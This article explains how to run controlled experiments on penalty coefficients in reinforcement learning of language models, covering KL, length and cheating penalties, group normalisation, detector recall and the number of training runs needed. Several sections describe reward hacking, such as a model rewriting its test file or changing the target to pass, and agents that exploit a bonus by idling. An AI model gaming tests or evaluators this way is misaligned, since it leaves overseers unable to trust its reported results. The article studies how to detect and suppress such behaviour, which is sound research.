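# A/B testing of penalty strengths in reinforcement learning when the measured outcome is also the training target

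## What is a penalty coefficient, and what does it mean to test one?

In reinforcement learning, a computer system does something, an evaluator gives the result a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers use this method to train robots to walk, programs to play games and language models to answer questions.

Training adjusts the *policy*, the rule by which the system chooses what to do. For a language model, the policy takes in a prompt and assigns a probability to every answer it might write. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. This is repeated with many other prompts. The ratings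 can come from almost anything that produces a number, such as a program that checks arithmetic, a suite of software tests, a second neural network, a human rater, or a count of thumbs-up clicks. The update uses only the number, so whatever the policy did to get a high one becomes more likely, whether or not the designer intended it.

### Reward minus penalty

A single score seldom covers everything a designer cares about. A right answer may run to ten pages, and a program may pass its tests because the model edited the tests. A common remedy is to measure the unwanted thing as well and subtract it. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

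E[R] − λ · E[C]

where R is the reward, C is the quantity under penalty, and E stands for the average over prompts and over the policy's own random choices. The number λ, zero or larger, is the *penalty coefficient*.

The penalty coefficient λ works as an exchange rate between penalty and reward. If a change in the policy raises the average reward by ΔR and the average penalty by ΔC, it improves the objective exactly when ΔR is greater than λ · ΔC. At λ = 0.5, one unit of penalty offsets half a unit of reward, so a change that adds one unit of penalty improves the objective only if it adds more than half a unit of reward. At λ = 0, the penalty has no effect, which leaves ordinary training.

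The value of λ is meaningful only relative to the scales of the reward and the penalty. If an engineer rescales the reward from a range of 0–1 to a range of 0–100 and leaves λ at 0.5, the penalty counts for a hundredth of what it did before. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue against fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements, partly because a coefficient "has no meaning on its own". Their larger objection is that λ sets a trade-off but doesn't specify how much of the penalized behavior is acceptable. A designer who will tolerate cheating in at most 1% of answers can't enter that limit in the formula above. She can only guess a λ, train, and measure the resulting rate.

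Sometimes no λ gives the desired rate. Ramirez and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which x lies between 0 and π/2, and the goal is to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is x = π/6. If a penalty replaces the limit, the goal becomes minimising cos x + λ sin x, and no λ makes π/6 the best choice. For every λ below 1, the best choice is x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. For every λ above 1, it is x = 0, where sin x is 0 but cos x is larger than the limit requires. They recommend stating the limit outright and using a constrained method. The simplest such method raises the coefficient while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy is below it. An experimenter who trains this way compares different limits instead of different coefficients.

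### Four things to penalise

The oldest practice in training chatbots is to penalise the model for moving away from where it started. The penalty is the KL divergence between the current policy and a *reference policy*, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, describes this penalty as the most popular safeguard of its kind as of 2026. Its coefficient is usually called β, and the reward it is weighed against usually comes from a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. To compute the KL divergence, take an answer the trained policy writes, divide the probability the trained policy gives it by the probability the reference policy gives it, and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this value over the answers the trained policy writes. If the reference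 policy would write an answer 5% of the time and the trained policy writes it 20% of the time, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is about 1.39. At β = 0.1, the penalty lowers that answer's reward by about 0.14.

In the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, β "prices movement away from the reference distribution". The policy that strikes the best bargain has a known form. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

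(reference probability) × exp(R / β)

so it is the reference policy tilted towards high-reward answers. At β = 0.5, an answer that earns one point more than another sees its odds against that other answer multiplied by e², or about 7.4. An answer to which the reference policy gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. There are two reasons to pay for staying close: the reference policy already writes fluent text, and the reward model learned from text much like it, so its scores are more trustworthy there.

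Length is simpler to penalise. Models that reason step by step can write thousands of words before answering, and generating those words costs money. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, then criticises, the simplest version of the penalty, in which a right answer earns 1 − λ × length and a wrong one earns 0. With λ at 0.0001 per token (a token is a word or part of one), a right answer of 2,000 tokens earns 0.8. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a variant that compares each right answer with the policy's other right answers to the same prompt, counts how many standard deviations longer or shorter it is, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. An answer of average length gets a penalty of 0.5 before multiplication by λ. At λ = 0.4 it earns 0.8, and an answer one standard deviation longer earns about 0.71. Under this variant,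 the penalties stay the same if all the answers shrink in proportion.

Penalizing cheating requires an evaluator that detects it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small environment based on an arithmetic game in which the model must reach a target using each given number once. For example, given 3, 5 and 7 and the target 22, it could write 3 × 5 + 7. The model receives one file containing the problem and another containing the test of the solution, and it can write to both. It can therefore solve the problem, change the target to something easy, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. A solution that fails the test earns 0, an honest pass earns 1, and a pass by cheating earns 1 − λ, with λ set to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. Even at λ = 0.75, a detected cheat earns 0.25, which is more than an honest failure earns, and λ would have to reach 1 to remove that advantage.

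The last case is the price of a wrong answer as against no answer. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, give a language model +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. This is the case in which the exchange rate is easiest to read, since at λ = 5 one error cancels five right answers. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, write out the arithmetic. If the model's answer has probability q of being right, answering earns q − λ(1 − q) on average and abstaining earns 0. Answering therefore pays when

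q > λ / (1 + λ)

which is a threshold of one half at λ = 1, five sixths at λ = 5 and ten elevenths at λ = 10. A coefficient here translates directly into a required confidence, something the other three penalties do not offer. The translation holds for an ideal policy, one that training has fully optimised and whose uncertainty matches its real chance of being right. He and colleagues are careful to call it a description of idealised behaviour and not a guarantee.

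### From web pages to training runs

An A/B test is a controlled experiment that compares two versions of something. *Introduction and Motivation* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) opens with an example from Microsoft's search engine Bing, where a developer randomly showed some users a new, longer headline on advertisements and others the old one, while the system logged clicks and revenue. The old version is the *control* (A) and the new one is the *treatment* (B). The *randomisation unit* is whatever is randomly assigned to a version, here a user. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) defines the treatment effect in the usual analysis as the average of the chosen metric under B minus its average under A. A test with more than two versions is called an A/B/n test and follows the same logic.

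In a test of a penalty, the coefficient takes the place of the headline, and a training run takes the place of the user. A *training run* is one complete training of a policy from the starting point, with its own random seed. The experimenter gives each run a value of λ and measures some outcome on the trained policy. All the runs at one value of λ make up an *arm*. The control arm might be λ = 0 or the value the team uses now. The effect of changing λ from one value to another is the average outcome in the second arm minus the average in the first.

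The unit in a penalty test is the training run, not the individual answer, because the coefficient λ acts on training. Ten thousand answers from one finished policy give a very precise picture of that policy, but they are only one observation of λ's effect, since another seed at the same λ might have produced a different policy. Each unit requires a full training run, so the experiment takes a lot of compute. For comparison, Kohavi and Longbotham recommend at least thousands of users for a web test.

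In an experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, the arms were separate models trained on logic puzzles at λ = 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The data, algorithm and settings were the same, apart from slight changes at λ = 0 to keep the output correctly formatted. The models also lost 0.5λ for an answer in the wrong format, so the arms differ in two penalties that increase together, one for wrong answers and one for wrong formatting.

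The treatment can also be a rule for changing the coefficient during training, in which case the arm is the whole schedule. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes a comparison with a schedule that divides β by the current iteration number, so the penalty weakens with each iteration.

Companies run another kind of A/B test on the same systems. Before a launch, OpenAI shows a candidate model to a small share of its users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage. The units are again users, and the treatment is one finished policy. This kind of test can establish which of two policies those users liked better, but not, by itself, what effect the coefficient had, because each policy may come from a single training run.

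### Proxy score and true score

Every kind of test requires someone to choose an outcome. The outcome people want is usually hard to measure, so they measure something close to it. The number the evaluator produces is the *proxy score*. The *true score* is the outcome people want, or the best available measurement of it that is never used in training.

Khalifa and colleagues built their arithmetic game so that the proxy score and the true score would both be easy to compute exactly. The proxy score is 1 if the test file reports a pass, and the true score is 1 if the expression equals the original target and uses the original numbers correctly. They don't use the true score for training in the main experiments. They define reward hacking as a proxy score of 1 with a true score of 0.

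The gap can arise without anyone tampering with a file. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) uses a grid world in which a simulated creature can eat only when it is not thirsty. The true score is how many of 200 time steps the creature spends not hungry. Learning from that score alone can be slow, so designers often add a reward for not being thirsty, as a hint. If the added reward is too large, the policy that earns the most reward is to stand by the water and drink.

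Economists and computer scientists call the general danger Goodhart's law, which Khalifa and colleagues quote in its usual form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Several mechanisms can make a measure fail this way, and a penalty guards against some better than others.

### Two loops

A measure can become a target in two places. One is the *inner loop*, the training itself, in which the policy acts, the evaluator scores its behavior, and the update raises the score. This repeats thousands of times, with λ fixed or on a preset schedule. The other is the *outer loop*, in which a person trains policies at several values of λ, looks at a score for each, keeps the value that did best, and perhaps tries a few more near it.

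Most of this work is done in the outer loop, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes as a cycle of proposing a reward, training a policy, evaluating its behaviour and revising the reward. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, note that people typically choose the KL penalty coefficient by rule of thumb or by searching over values. Eureka, one of the automated methods that *A Bird's-Eye View* compares, replaces the person with a language model. The language model writes eight reward functions, the system trains a policy under each, and the best reward function goes back to the language model for revision. Since most of these rewards are weighted sums, the later rounds mainly adjust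 coefficients.

Let π(λ) be the policy that the inner loop produces at coefficient λ, and let S be the score the person looks at. The outer loop picks the λ that maximizes S(π(λ)). The *training evaluator* produces R during training, and the *selection evaluator* produces S. They can be the same, and using one evaluator for both is the easy and obvious choice.

In the arithmetic game, an experimenter might compare two arms, λ = 0.25 and λ = 0.75, by the share of problems that pass the test file. A rewritten test counts as a pass in both arms. If the weaker penalty leaves more cheating, its arm can have the higher pass rate, and the experimenter would then choose the λ that allows more of the behaviour the penalty was meant to remove. In this game, she could catch the mistake by checking the expressions against the original problems. Where no exact true score exists, she needs an *audit evaluator*,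 a third measurement that is not used in training or in choosing λ.

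## Does doubling the coefficient double the pressure on the learner?

In the objective E[R] − λ · E[C], doubling λ doubles the amount subtracted for each unit of C. But the training algorithm first converts each answer's reward into another number, the *advantage*, and changes the policy in proportion to it. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero changes nothing. A penalty therefore puts pressure on the learner through its effect on the advantages, which can be much smaller or much larger than the arm's coefficient suggests.

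### How group normalisation treats λ

A widely used algorithm for training language models on reasoning tasks is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, the evaluator scores them, and the algorithm computes for each answer i

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / SD(r)

where r_i is the answer's reward after subtraction of any penalty, and the mean and standard deviation (SD) run over the answers to that one prompt. This step is *group normalisation*. In practice, programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero.

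If one of four failed answers also triggers a penalty, the group's rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −λ. Their mean is −λ/4 and their SD is 0.433λ. The three unpenalised answers lie 0.25λ above the mean, so each gets an advantage of 0.25λ / 0.433λ, or 0.58. The penalised answer lies 0.75λ below the mean and gets −1.73. The λ cancels, so a coefficient of 0.01 and a coefficient of 10 produce the same update. (Some software uses a slightly different SD formula, which gives 0.5 and −1.5, but the λ still cancels.) A coefficient of exactly zero makes all four rewards equal and produces no update. In groups like this one, an experiment with λ = 0, 0.1 and 0.2 therefore compares only two distinct conditions, because 0.1 and 0.2 produce the same update.

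If two of the four answers pass the tests, one honestly and one by a cheat that the detector catches, the rewards are 1, 1 − λ, 0 and 0, with a mean of (2 − λ)/4. The cheat's reward is below the mean only when 1 − λ < (2 − λ)/4, or λ > 2/3. At any smaller λ, the update still makes the cheat more likely, though it raises the probability of the honest pass by more.

| λ | Honest pass | Penalised cheat | Each failure |
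|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 0.70 | −0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| 0.75 | 1.68 | −0.15 | −0.76 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.74 | −1.72 | 0.49 |

Doubling λ from 0.25 to 0.5 slightly more than doubles the gap between the honest pass and the cheat, from 0.56 to 1.21, but doubling it from 1 to 2 widens the gap only from 2.31 to 2.83. A very heavy penalty can also leave the learner little incentive to solve the task. At λ = 10, the failures have positive advantages, so the update encourages them, and the gap between an honest pass and a failure is only 0.25, compared with 2.24 at λ = 0.25.

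The threshold of 2/3 is specific to this group. An answer has a negative advantage when its reward is below the average of the other answers, so the threshold is 1 minus that average. If the other three answers are failures, λ must exceed 1. If all three are honest passes, any positive λ gives the cheat an advantage of −1.73. So as a policy learns to solve more problems honestly, a fixed λ discourages cheating more strongly.

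The division by the SD multiplies every advantage in a group by the same number, so it can't turn encouragement into discouragement. What it changes is how much that group counts beside the other groups in the update. Without the division, the group of four failures at λ = 0.01 would have no advantage larger than 0.0075 in size, and would hardly register beside groups in which some answers succeeded. With the division, it counts in full. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the general formula. When the algorithm adds up rewards and penalties before normalising, the weight that actually applies to a penalty C, measured in its own SDs, is

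λ × SD(C) / SD(total reward)

In the all-failed group, only the penalty varies, so the SD of the total is λ × SD(C) and the effective weight is 1 for every λ.

### A sweep in which every arm collapsed

The practical effect depends on how common such groups are. They are common when a task is hard and success is rare, as in Wang's experiments on language-model agents in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026). The main environment was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which an episode lasts up to 50 steps and earns a reward of 10 for success or 0 for failure. Wang also had the agent predict what it would observe next, and added a bonus of λ times the change in its prediction accuracy from one step to the next. The algebra is the same for a bonus as for a penalty. Over an episode the changes add up to the last accuracy minus the first, so the bonus can shift the total reward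 by at most λ, which at λ = 0.1 is 1% of the reward for success.

Wang's Proposition 1 states the cancellation for groups in which every attempt fails. If s_i is the accumulated change in accuracy in attempt i, and if λ times its spread is much larger than every other source of spread, the advantage tends to

(s_i − mean(s)) / SD(s)

which contains no λ. The condition is important because the agent also lost 0.1 for each invalid action. If that penalty dominates the spread instead, the advantage again contains no λ, because the bonus has dropped out of it. Only when the two are of similar size does λ make a difference.

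Wang then trained a model with 4 billion parameters at λ = 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. All three arms collapsed to success rates of 0% or 1%, while training without the bonus reached 49.5%. The largest advantages had magnitudes between 7.2 and 9.1, with no trend across λ. (They can exceed 1.73 because this software pools up to 200 steps from four attempts into one group.) The collapsed agents predicted their observations perfectly and let the time run out. Gradually lowering λ to zero also failed. The agent's performance began to decline when λ had fallen to about 0.068, and it never recovered.

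Removing only the division by the SD brought the success rate back to 51.6%. Without the division, the bonus contributes λ(s_i − mean(s)) to the advantage, so halving λ halves its contribution. An arm with neither the division nor the bonus reached 52.6%, which suggests that the bonus provided no benefit. Dropping the all-failed groups from the update while keeping the division also prevented the collapse, but the success rate reached only 39.6%.

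The sweep is weak statistical evidence because the two lower settings had one seed each and every model came from one family. Wang's software also recorded only batch averages of the bonus and the invalid-action penalty, so we can't tell from the sweep which of them produced the spread. The evidence against the bonus comes from the comparison with ordinary training, which had the same invalid-action penalty and did not collapse. But the cancellation follows from arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on the number of seeds. Someone who had run only this sweep could have concluded that the bonus ruins training at any strength, even though the three arms were in effect one treatment.

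The division can still be worth keeping. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that it works as an adaptive step size, taking larger steps on prompts where the reward varies little and the objective is smoother. In their experiments on mathematics problems, it helped a model of 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion the normalisation schemes were statistically indistinguishable. Their analysis covers a single right-or-wrong reward, where the spread within a group carries information about the task, unlike in Wang's all-failed groups. In a penalty test, the choice of normalisation is part of the treatment, and a result about λ under one scheme doesn't transfer to another.

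### Normalising each reward on its own

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) moves the division instead of dropping it. The algorithm normalises each reward separately within the group, multiplies the results by their weights and adds them, then normalises the sums across the whole batch of prompts. It was designed to preserve information that GRPO loses. Suppose a prompt has two answers and two rewards, each 0 or 1, and one answer earns nothing. GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other answer earns one reward or both. Separate normalisation gives −1.41 and 1.41 when it earns both, so satisfying both requirements produces a stronger push.

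For the four failed answers, separate normalisation gives three of them 0.58λ and the fourth −1.73λ, so the values again depend on the coefficient, at least until the step across the batch. If only the penalty varied in the batch, that step would divide λ out again. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) contains the algebra for a single reward, whose weight cancels in the same way.

Separate normalisation also changes the λ above which the penalty discourages the cheat in the mixed group, which has one honest pass, one cheat and two failures. The honest pass and the cheat each have a normalised reward of 1, and the cheat has a normalised penalty of 1.73. The cheat's advantage before the batch step is therefore 1 − 1.73λ, which is negative when λ exceeds 0.58. At λ = 0.6, GRPO makes the cheat more likely and GDPO makes it less likely, even though the answers and the arm's label are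 the same.

The 0.58 is also the correlation between reward and cheating within that group, for a reason that *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju, 2026) explains. It shows that when normalised rewards correlate, each one's covariance with the total is its own weight plus each other reward's weight multiplied by the correlation between the two. For a reward with weight 1 and a penalty with weight −λ, the covariance between the total and the penalised behaviour is ρ − λ, where ρ is the correlation between the reward and that behaviour. The penalty therefore outweighs the reward for cheating only when λ exceeds ρ. The more reliably cheating earns the reward, the more of λ goes to cancelling that reward.

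Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct for correlation by transforming the normalised rewards so that they no longer correlate, a step called whitening. But the stated coefficients can still mislead, because whitening can turn a positive weight negative. For two positive weights a and b, where a is larger, this happens to b whenever the correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), which is 0.55 for weights of 1.0 and 0.3. In one of their mathematics experiments, where the correlation was about 0.98 early in training, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 because training was pushing it down. On a tool-calling task with three or four rewards, whitening raised the training reward by just under 4% compared with GDPO but did not improve accuracy on held-out problems.

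*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) addresses differences in scale between rewards. The squared denominator in GRPO is the sum of all the variances and covariances of the rewards, so a reward measured in large units can dominate it. In the paper's worked example, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the sum. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations and leaves the numerator unchanged, which preserves the weights the designer chose. In the all-failed group, this gives three advantages of 0.25λ and one of −0.75λ, so the pressure is proportional to λ. CorrGRPO's average pass rate across four programming benchmarks was 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points higher than GRPO's, depending on model size.

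The coefficient is still not a reliable measure of the pressure on the learner. Olaleye and colleagues point out that GDPO divides each reward by its spread on each prompt, so a reward counts for more on prompts where it hardly varies. A length penalty then has much the same effect on a group of answers between 1,990 and 2,010 tokens long as on a group between 500 and 5,000. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that normalising rewards separately still implicitly weights rewards that may conflict. When Wang tried a GDPO-style version of the prediction bonus, training did not collapse, but it reached only 27.9% and 32.1% with two seeds, against 42.9% and 40.7% for ordinary training with the same seeds.

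Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, with one reward for a right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They tested weights of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on the length reward. On problems from the AIME competition, cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. They explain that staying short is much easier than being right, so the model learns it first whatever the weight. The normalisation formula may also contribute, because once every answer in a group fits the limit, the length reward is constant within that group and exerts no pressure at any weight. When they gave the length reward only for right answers, lowering its weight from 1.0 to 0.25 steadily raised the share of over-long answers.

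They also tested GRPO without the division by the SD, the change that had rescued Wang's agents, on a tool-calling task with two rewards. The model followed the required output format in 0% of its answers, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO.

### Detectors that miss

So far the detector has caught every cheat. Suppose instead that its recall is s, and for the moment that it never flags an honest answer. A cheat earns 1 − λ when the detector catches it and 1 when it doesn't, which averages 1 − sλ. Training discourages cheating, on average, only when this is below the group's average reward. If that average is 0.2, the condition is

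1 − sλ < 0.2, or λ > 0.8 / s

To discourage cheating, λ must exceed 0.89 when the detector's recall is 0.9, and 1.6 when its recall is 0.5. An experimenter who replaces the better detector with the worse one and leaves λ at 1 therefore starts encouraging cheating.

Recalls as low as this are realistic. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports the share of wrong answers caught by three kinds of checker: 82–91% for public tests on programming problems, 35–56% for constraint checks on logic puzzles, and 9–13% for a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems. These checkers were looking for wrong answers, not cheating. But if a cheating detector did as badly as the self-checking model, λ would have to be between 6 and 9 in the example above. As the table showed, a coefficient that large causes its own damage whenever the detector fires.

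False alarms also reduce the pressure. If the detector flags a share f of honest answers, an honest pass earns 1 − fλ on average, and the gap between honest and cheating passes is λ(s − f). With 90% recall and 10% false alarms, a coefficient of 1 gives a gap of 0.8. With 50% recall and the same false alarms, λ must be 2 to give the same gap. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) derives the factor s − f for evaluators that misjudge right and wrong answers, where it scales the whole training signal. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) recommends estimating this factor early, because when it is zero or negative, more training either achieves nothing or makes the policy worse. For a penalty, if s is no larger than f, honest answers lose at least as much reward on average as cheating ones, and raising λ only does more harm.

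These are averages over many cheats. Within one group, the update makes detected cheats less likely and missed ones more likely, so if the missed cheats share a feature, training favours cheats with that feature. Recall measured before training is therefore only a starting value. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) makes a similar point about evaluators of correctness, whose initial average error rate does not predict their effect on training.

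### Where the KL penalty sits

The penalty on KL divergence adds a complication because programmers can put it in either of two places. Some subtract it from the reward, like any other penalty. Others add it to the *loss*, the quantity whose slope the training software computes to update the model's parameters. The usual form of GRPO has the KL penalty in the loss.

With group normalisation, the effect of β depends on whether the KL penalty is in the reward or the loss. A penalty in the reward is divided by the SD, so β cancels, just as λ did, in a group of failed answers that differ only in that penalty. A penalty in the loss is not divided, so β is weighed against a rescaled reward. If half the answers to a prompt are right, the SD of a 0-or-1 reward is 0.5, and β = 0.1 acts like 0.05 on the original scale. If 5% are right, the SD is 0.22 and β acts like 0.022. The same β constrains the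 policy less on hard prompts, until every answer fails and only the KL penalty affects the update.

Different ways of estimating the divergence from samples can also give different values for the same answer. For the earlier example of an answer with probabilities of 20% and 5%, the K1 estimator gives the logarithm of the ratio, 1.39. The K3 estimator takes the inverse ratio r, here 0.25, and computes r − 1 − ln r, which is 0.64. Averaged over the policy's own answers, both equal the true KL divergence, but their slopes differ, and training follows the slope rather than the value.

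Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested both estimators in both locations. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, using an algorithm that does not divide by the SD. The clearest case is K1 in the loss, where the slope averages exactly zero because raising the probability of some answers must lower that of others. In theory, every β is therefore equivalent to β = 0. In practice, the term added noise, some runs became unstable, and the stable ones performed like runs with no KL penalty. A sweep of β in this configuration varies only the amount of noise. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also derives the zero average slope.

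K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β. The remaining two combinations, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, trained stably, but only K1 in the reward gives the gradient of the intended penalty. At β = 0.05, it scored 19% higher in relative terms than K3 in the loss on physics, chemistry and biology questions with one model, and about 4% higher with the other. Two laboratories that both report β = 0.05 may therefore have run different treatments.

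### Setting a limit in place of a coefficient

If λ is such a poor guide to pressure, an obvious response is to stop choosing it and use the constrained method that Ramirez and colleagues recommend. With a limit d on the rate of unwanted behaviour, a typical rule for adjusting the coefficient, now called a multiplier, is

new λ = old λ + η × (measured rate − d), but never below zero

where η is a small step size. The designer doesn't need to know the exchange rate in advance.

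Girgis and colleagues compared fixed weights with multipliers that adjusted during training on a driving benchmark. Before reinforcement learning, their model stayed within the drivable area in 78.9% of the real scenes. With fixed weights that gave this requirement 80% of the total weight, compliance fell to 64.3% when they added the rewards before normalising and to 76.5% when they normalised each reward first. With adjusting multipliers and a target of 99%, compliance rose to 88.7% and 92.8% respectively, still short of the target.

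Group normalisation can interfere with an adaptive multiplier too, as the gap between 88.7% and 92.8% shows. When Girgis and colleagues added the rewards first, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and still didn't bring compliance to the target. In a small grid world with lava to avoid and a battery to keep charged, the multipliers stayed small, but violations dropped almost to zero, well below the permitted 1%, because the effective weights were much larger than the multipliers. Normalising each signal separately let the violation rates rise towards the 1% limit, which is acceptable to a designer who sets that limit.

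When the arms differ in the limit, the multiplier is an outcome to measure rather than a setting. Lowering the limit from 5% to 1% therefore tests the effect of requiring stricter behaviour, whatever pressure that takes. If a policy would violate the rule only 0.5% of the time anyway, the multiplier can stay at zero in both arms, which makes them the same treatment. The limit also applies to the violations the detector reports, not to all violations. If the detector has 50% recall and no false alarms, holding detected violations at 1% allows an actual rate of 2%, and adjusting the multiplier won't reveal the difference.

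### What to log

The most direct measure of pressure is the average advantage of the penalised answers, together with the share of them that have a positive advantage. If that share is large, training is encouraging behaviour that the penalty was supposed to suppress, whatever the value of λ. Where a hand check or an exact test can identify cheats that the detector missed, their advantages should be recorded too.

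To explain those numbers, the experimenter needs the SD of the reward and of each penalty *within groups*, logged separately. From these she can compute the effective weight, λ × SD(C) / SD(total reward), at every point in training. Batch averages are not enough, as Wang's runs showed. The share of groups in which every answer failed is also worth tracking, because in one of Wang's runs it climbed from a little over half to 100% as the policy collapsed. The size of the largest advantages is another useful signal that is easy to log. It was around 0.1 without the division and between 5 and 9 with it. If the algorithm whitens its rewards, the log should also show whether any weight has turned negative. Olaleye and colleagues provide an index for this.

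The experimenter should measure the detector's recall and false alarms on a labelled sample of the policy's current answers, several times during training and in each arm. If the multiplier is adaptive, she also needs to record its value and the measured violation rate throughout training, because two runs can finish at the same λ after very different histories.

The remaining settings are easy to overlook because software libraries fill them in by default. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, advises recording which KL estimator a run used, whether it was in the reward or the loss, and how the software averaged the loss over tokens and answers. The same recipe gives different numbers in three popular libraries because they average the loss differently by default. The record should also include whether the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, and whether a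 "group" means four whole attempts or the two hundred steps inside them.

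## What should be randomised, repeated and held fixed?

An experimenter can't attribute a difference between two arms to the penalty coefficient until she knows how much runs with the *same* coefficient differ. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) trained two groups of five runs to control a simulated running robot, using the same algorithm and settings and changing only the random seeds. The difference between the groups was still statistically significant on a standard test (p = 0.031).

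### One run is one observation

The experimental unit is the training run, so training one policy per arm and testing each on a million prompts compares two policies, not two penalty coefficients. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) liken a trained agent to one laboratory rat, and the algorithm with all its settings to the subspecies.

An arm's score varies for two reasons. Training runs differ in how good a policy they produce, with a standard deviation of σ_run. The test also contains only a sample of prompts, and results differ from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of σ_prompt. With n runs per arm and m test prompts per run, the standard error of the arm's mean is

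SE = √( σ_run² / n + σ_prompt² / (n × m) )

Testing on more prompts reduces the error from sampling prompts, but not the variation between training runs. Suppose the pass rate is near 50%, so the standard deviation across prompts (σ_prompt) is about 50 percentage points, and the standard deviation across runs (σ_run) is 4 points. One run tested on 500 prompts then has a standard error of 4.6 points. Testing that run on a million prompts would lower the error to about 4.0 points, the minimum for a single run, while testing four runs on 500 prompts each would lower it to 2.3.

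The formula assumes a fresh sample of prompts for every run. Giving all runs the same test prompts is better, because an unusually hard set then lowers scores in both arms and mostly cancels out of the difference. Too few prompts can still make a comparison unreliable. *What Broke & Why* reports a search agent that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on 500. The 95% margin of error is about ±16 points at 36 questions and ±4.4 at 500.

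The seed randomises different things in different software. In *WinDOM* (2026), a project that trains models to operate graphical interfaces, the seed selected 8,000 training prompts from a larger pool, set their order and controlled the sampling of answers. Every run started from a byte-identical checkpoint. Most language-model experiments also start all their runs from the same model, so the spread between runs reflects the randomness of reinforcement learning from that model. Repeating the runs can't show whether λ would have the same effect on a different model.

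### How many runs?

The number of runs depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, d. For a test with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting d (its *power*), each arm needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs, 1.96 comes from the false-positive rate and 0.84 from the power. With σ = 4 points and d = 3, this gives 28, and a correction for small samples raises it to 29 runs per arm, or 58 in all. A difference of 2 points needs 64 runs per arm, and a difference of 1 point about 250.

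The least reliable input to this calculation is σ, which small pilot studies underestimate on average, sometimes badly. In an example from Colas and colleagues, a correct estimate leads to 17 runs per arm, while an unlucky but realistic estimate from five pilot runs leads to 7. They advise at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than most large language model experiments use in total.

Each outcome also has its own σ. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning of a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three seeds, more than the effect of any data or recipe change the project tested. Yet all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, at an average length of 132 to 152 words. A few runs might therefore be enough to measure a length penalty's effect on length, but not its effect on accuracy.

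The spread of results can also differ between arms. *PRIOR* (2026) compares two starting points for reinforcement learning. Three runs from one had a standard deviation of 0.19 points, and three runs from the other had a standard deviation of 1.08. A penalty might also make training more or less reliable without changing the average, which would be worth reporting even so. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal spreads. If the experimenter knows in advance that one arm is noisier, she should give it more runs.

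Adding arms raises the chance of a false positive. If an experimenter compares five coefficients with a control and uses the Bonferroni correction, she tests each at the 1% level instead of 5%, which raises the number of runs needed per arm from 29 to about 43. Separately, picking the best of many coefficients biases the winner's score.

### From five seeds to fifty

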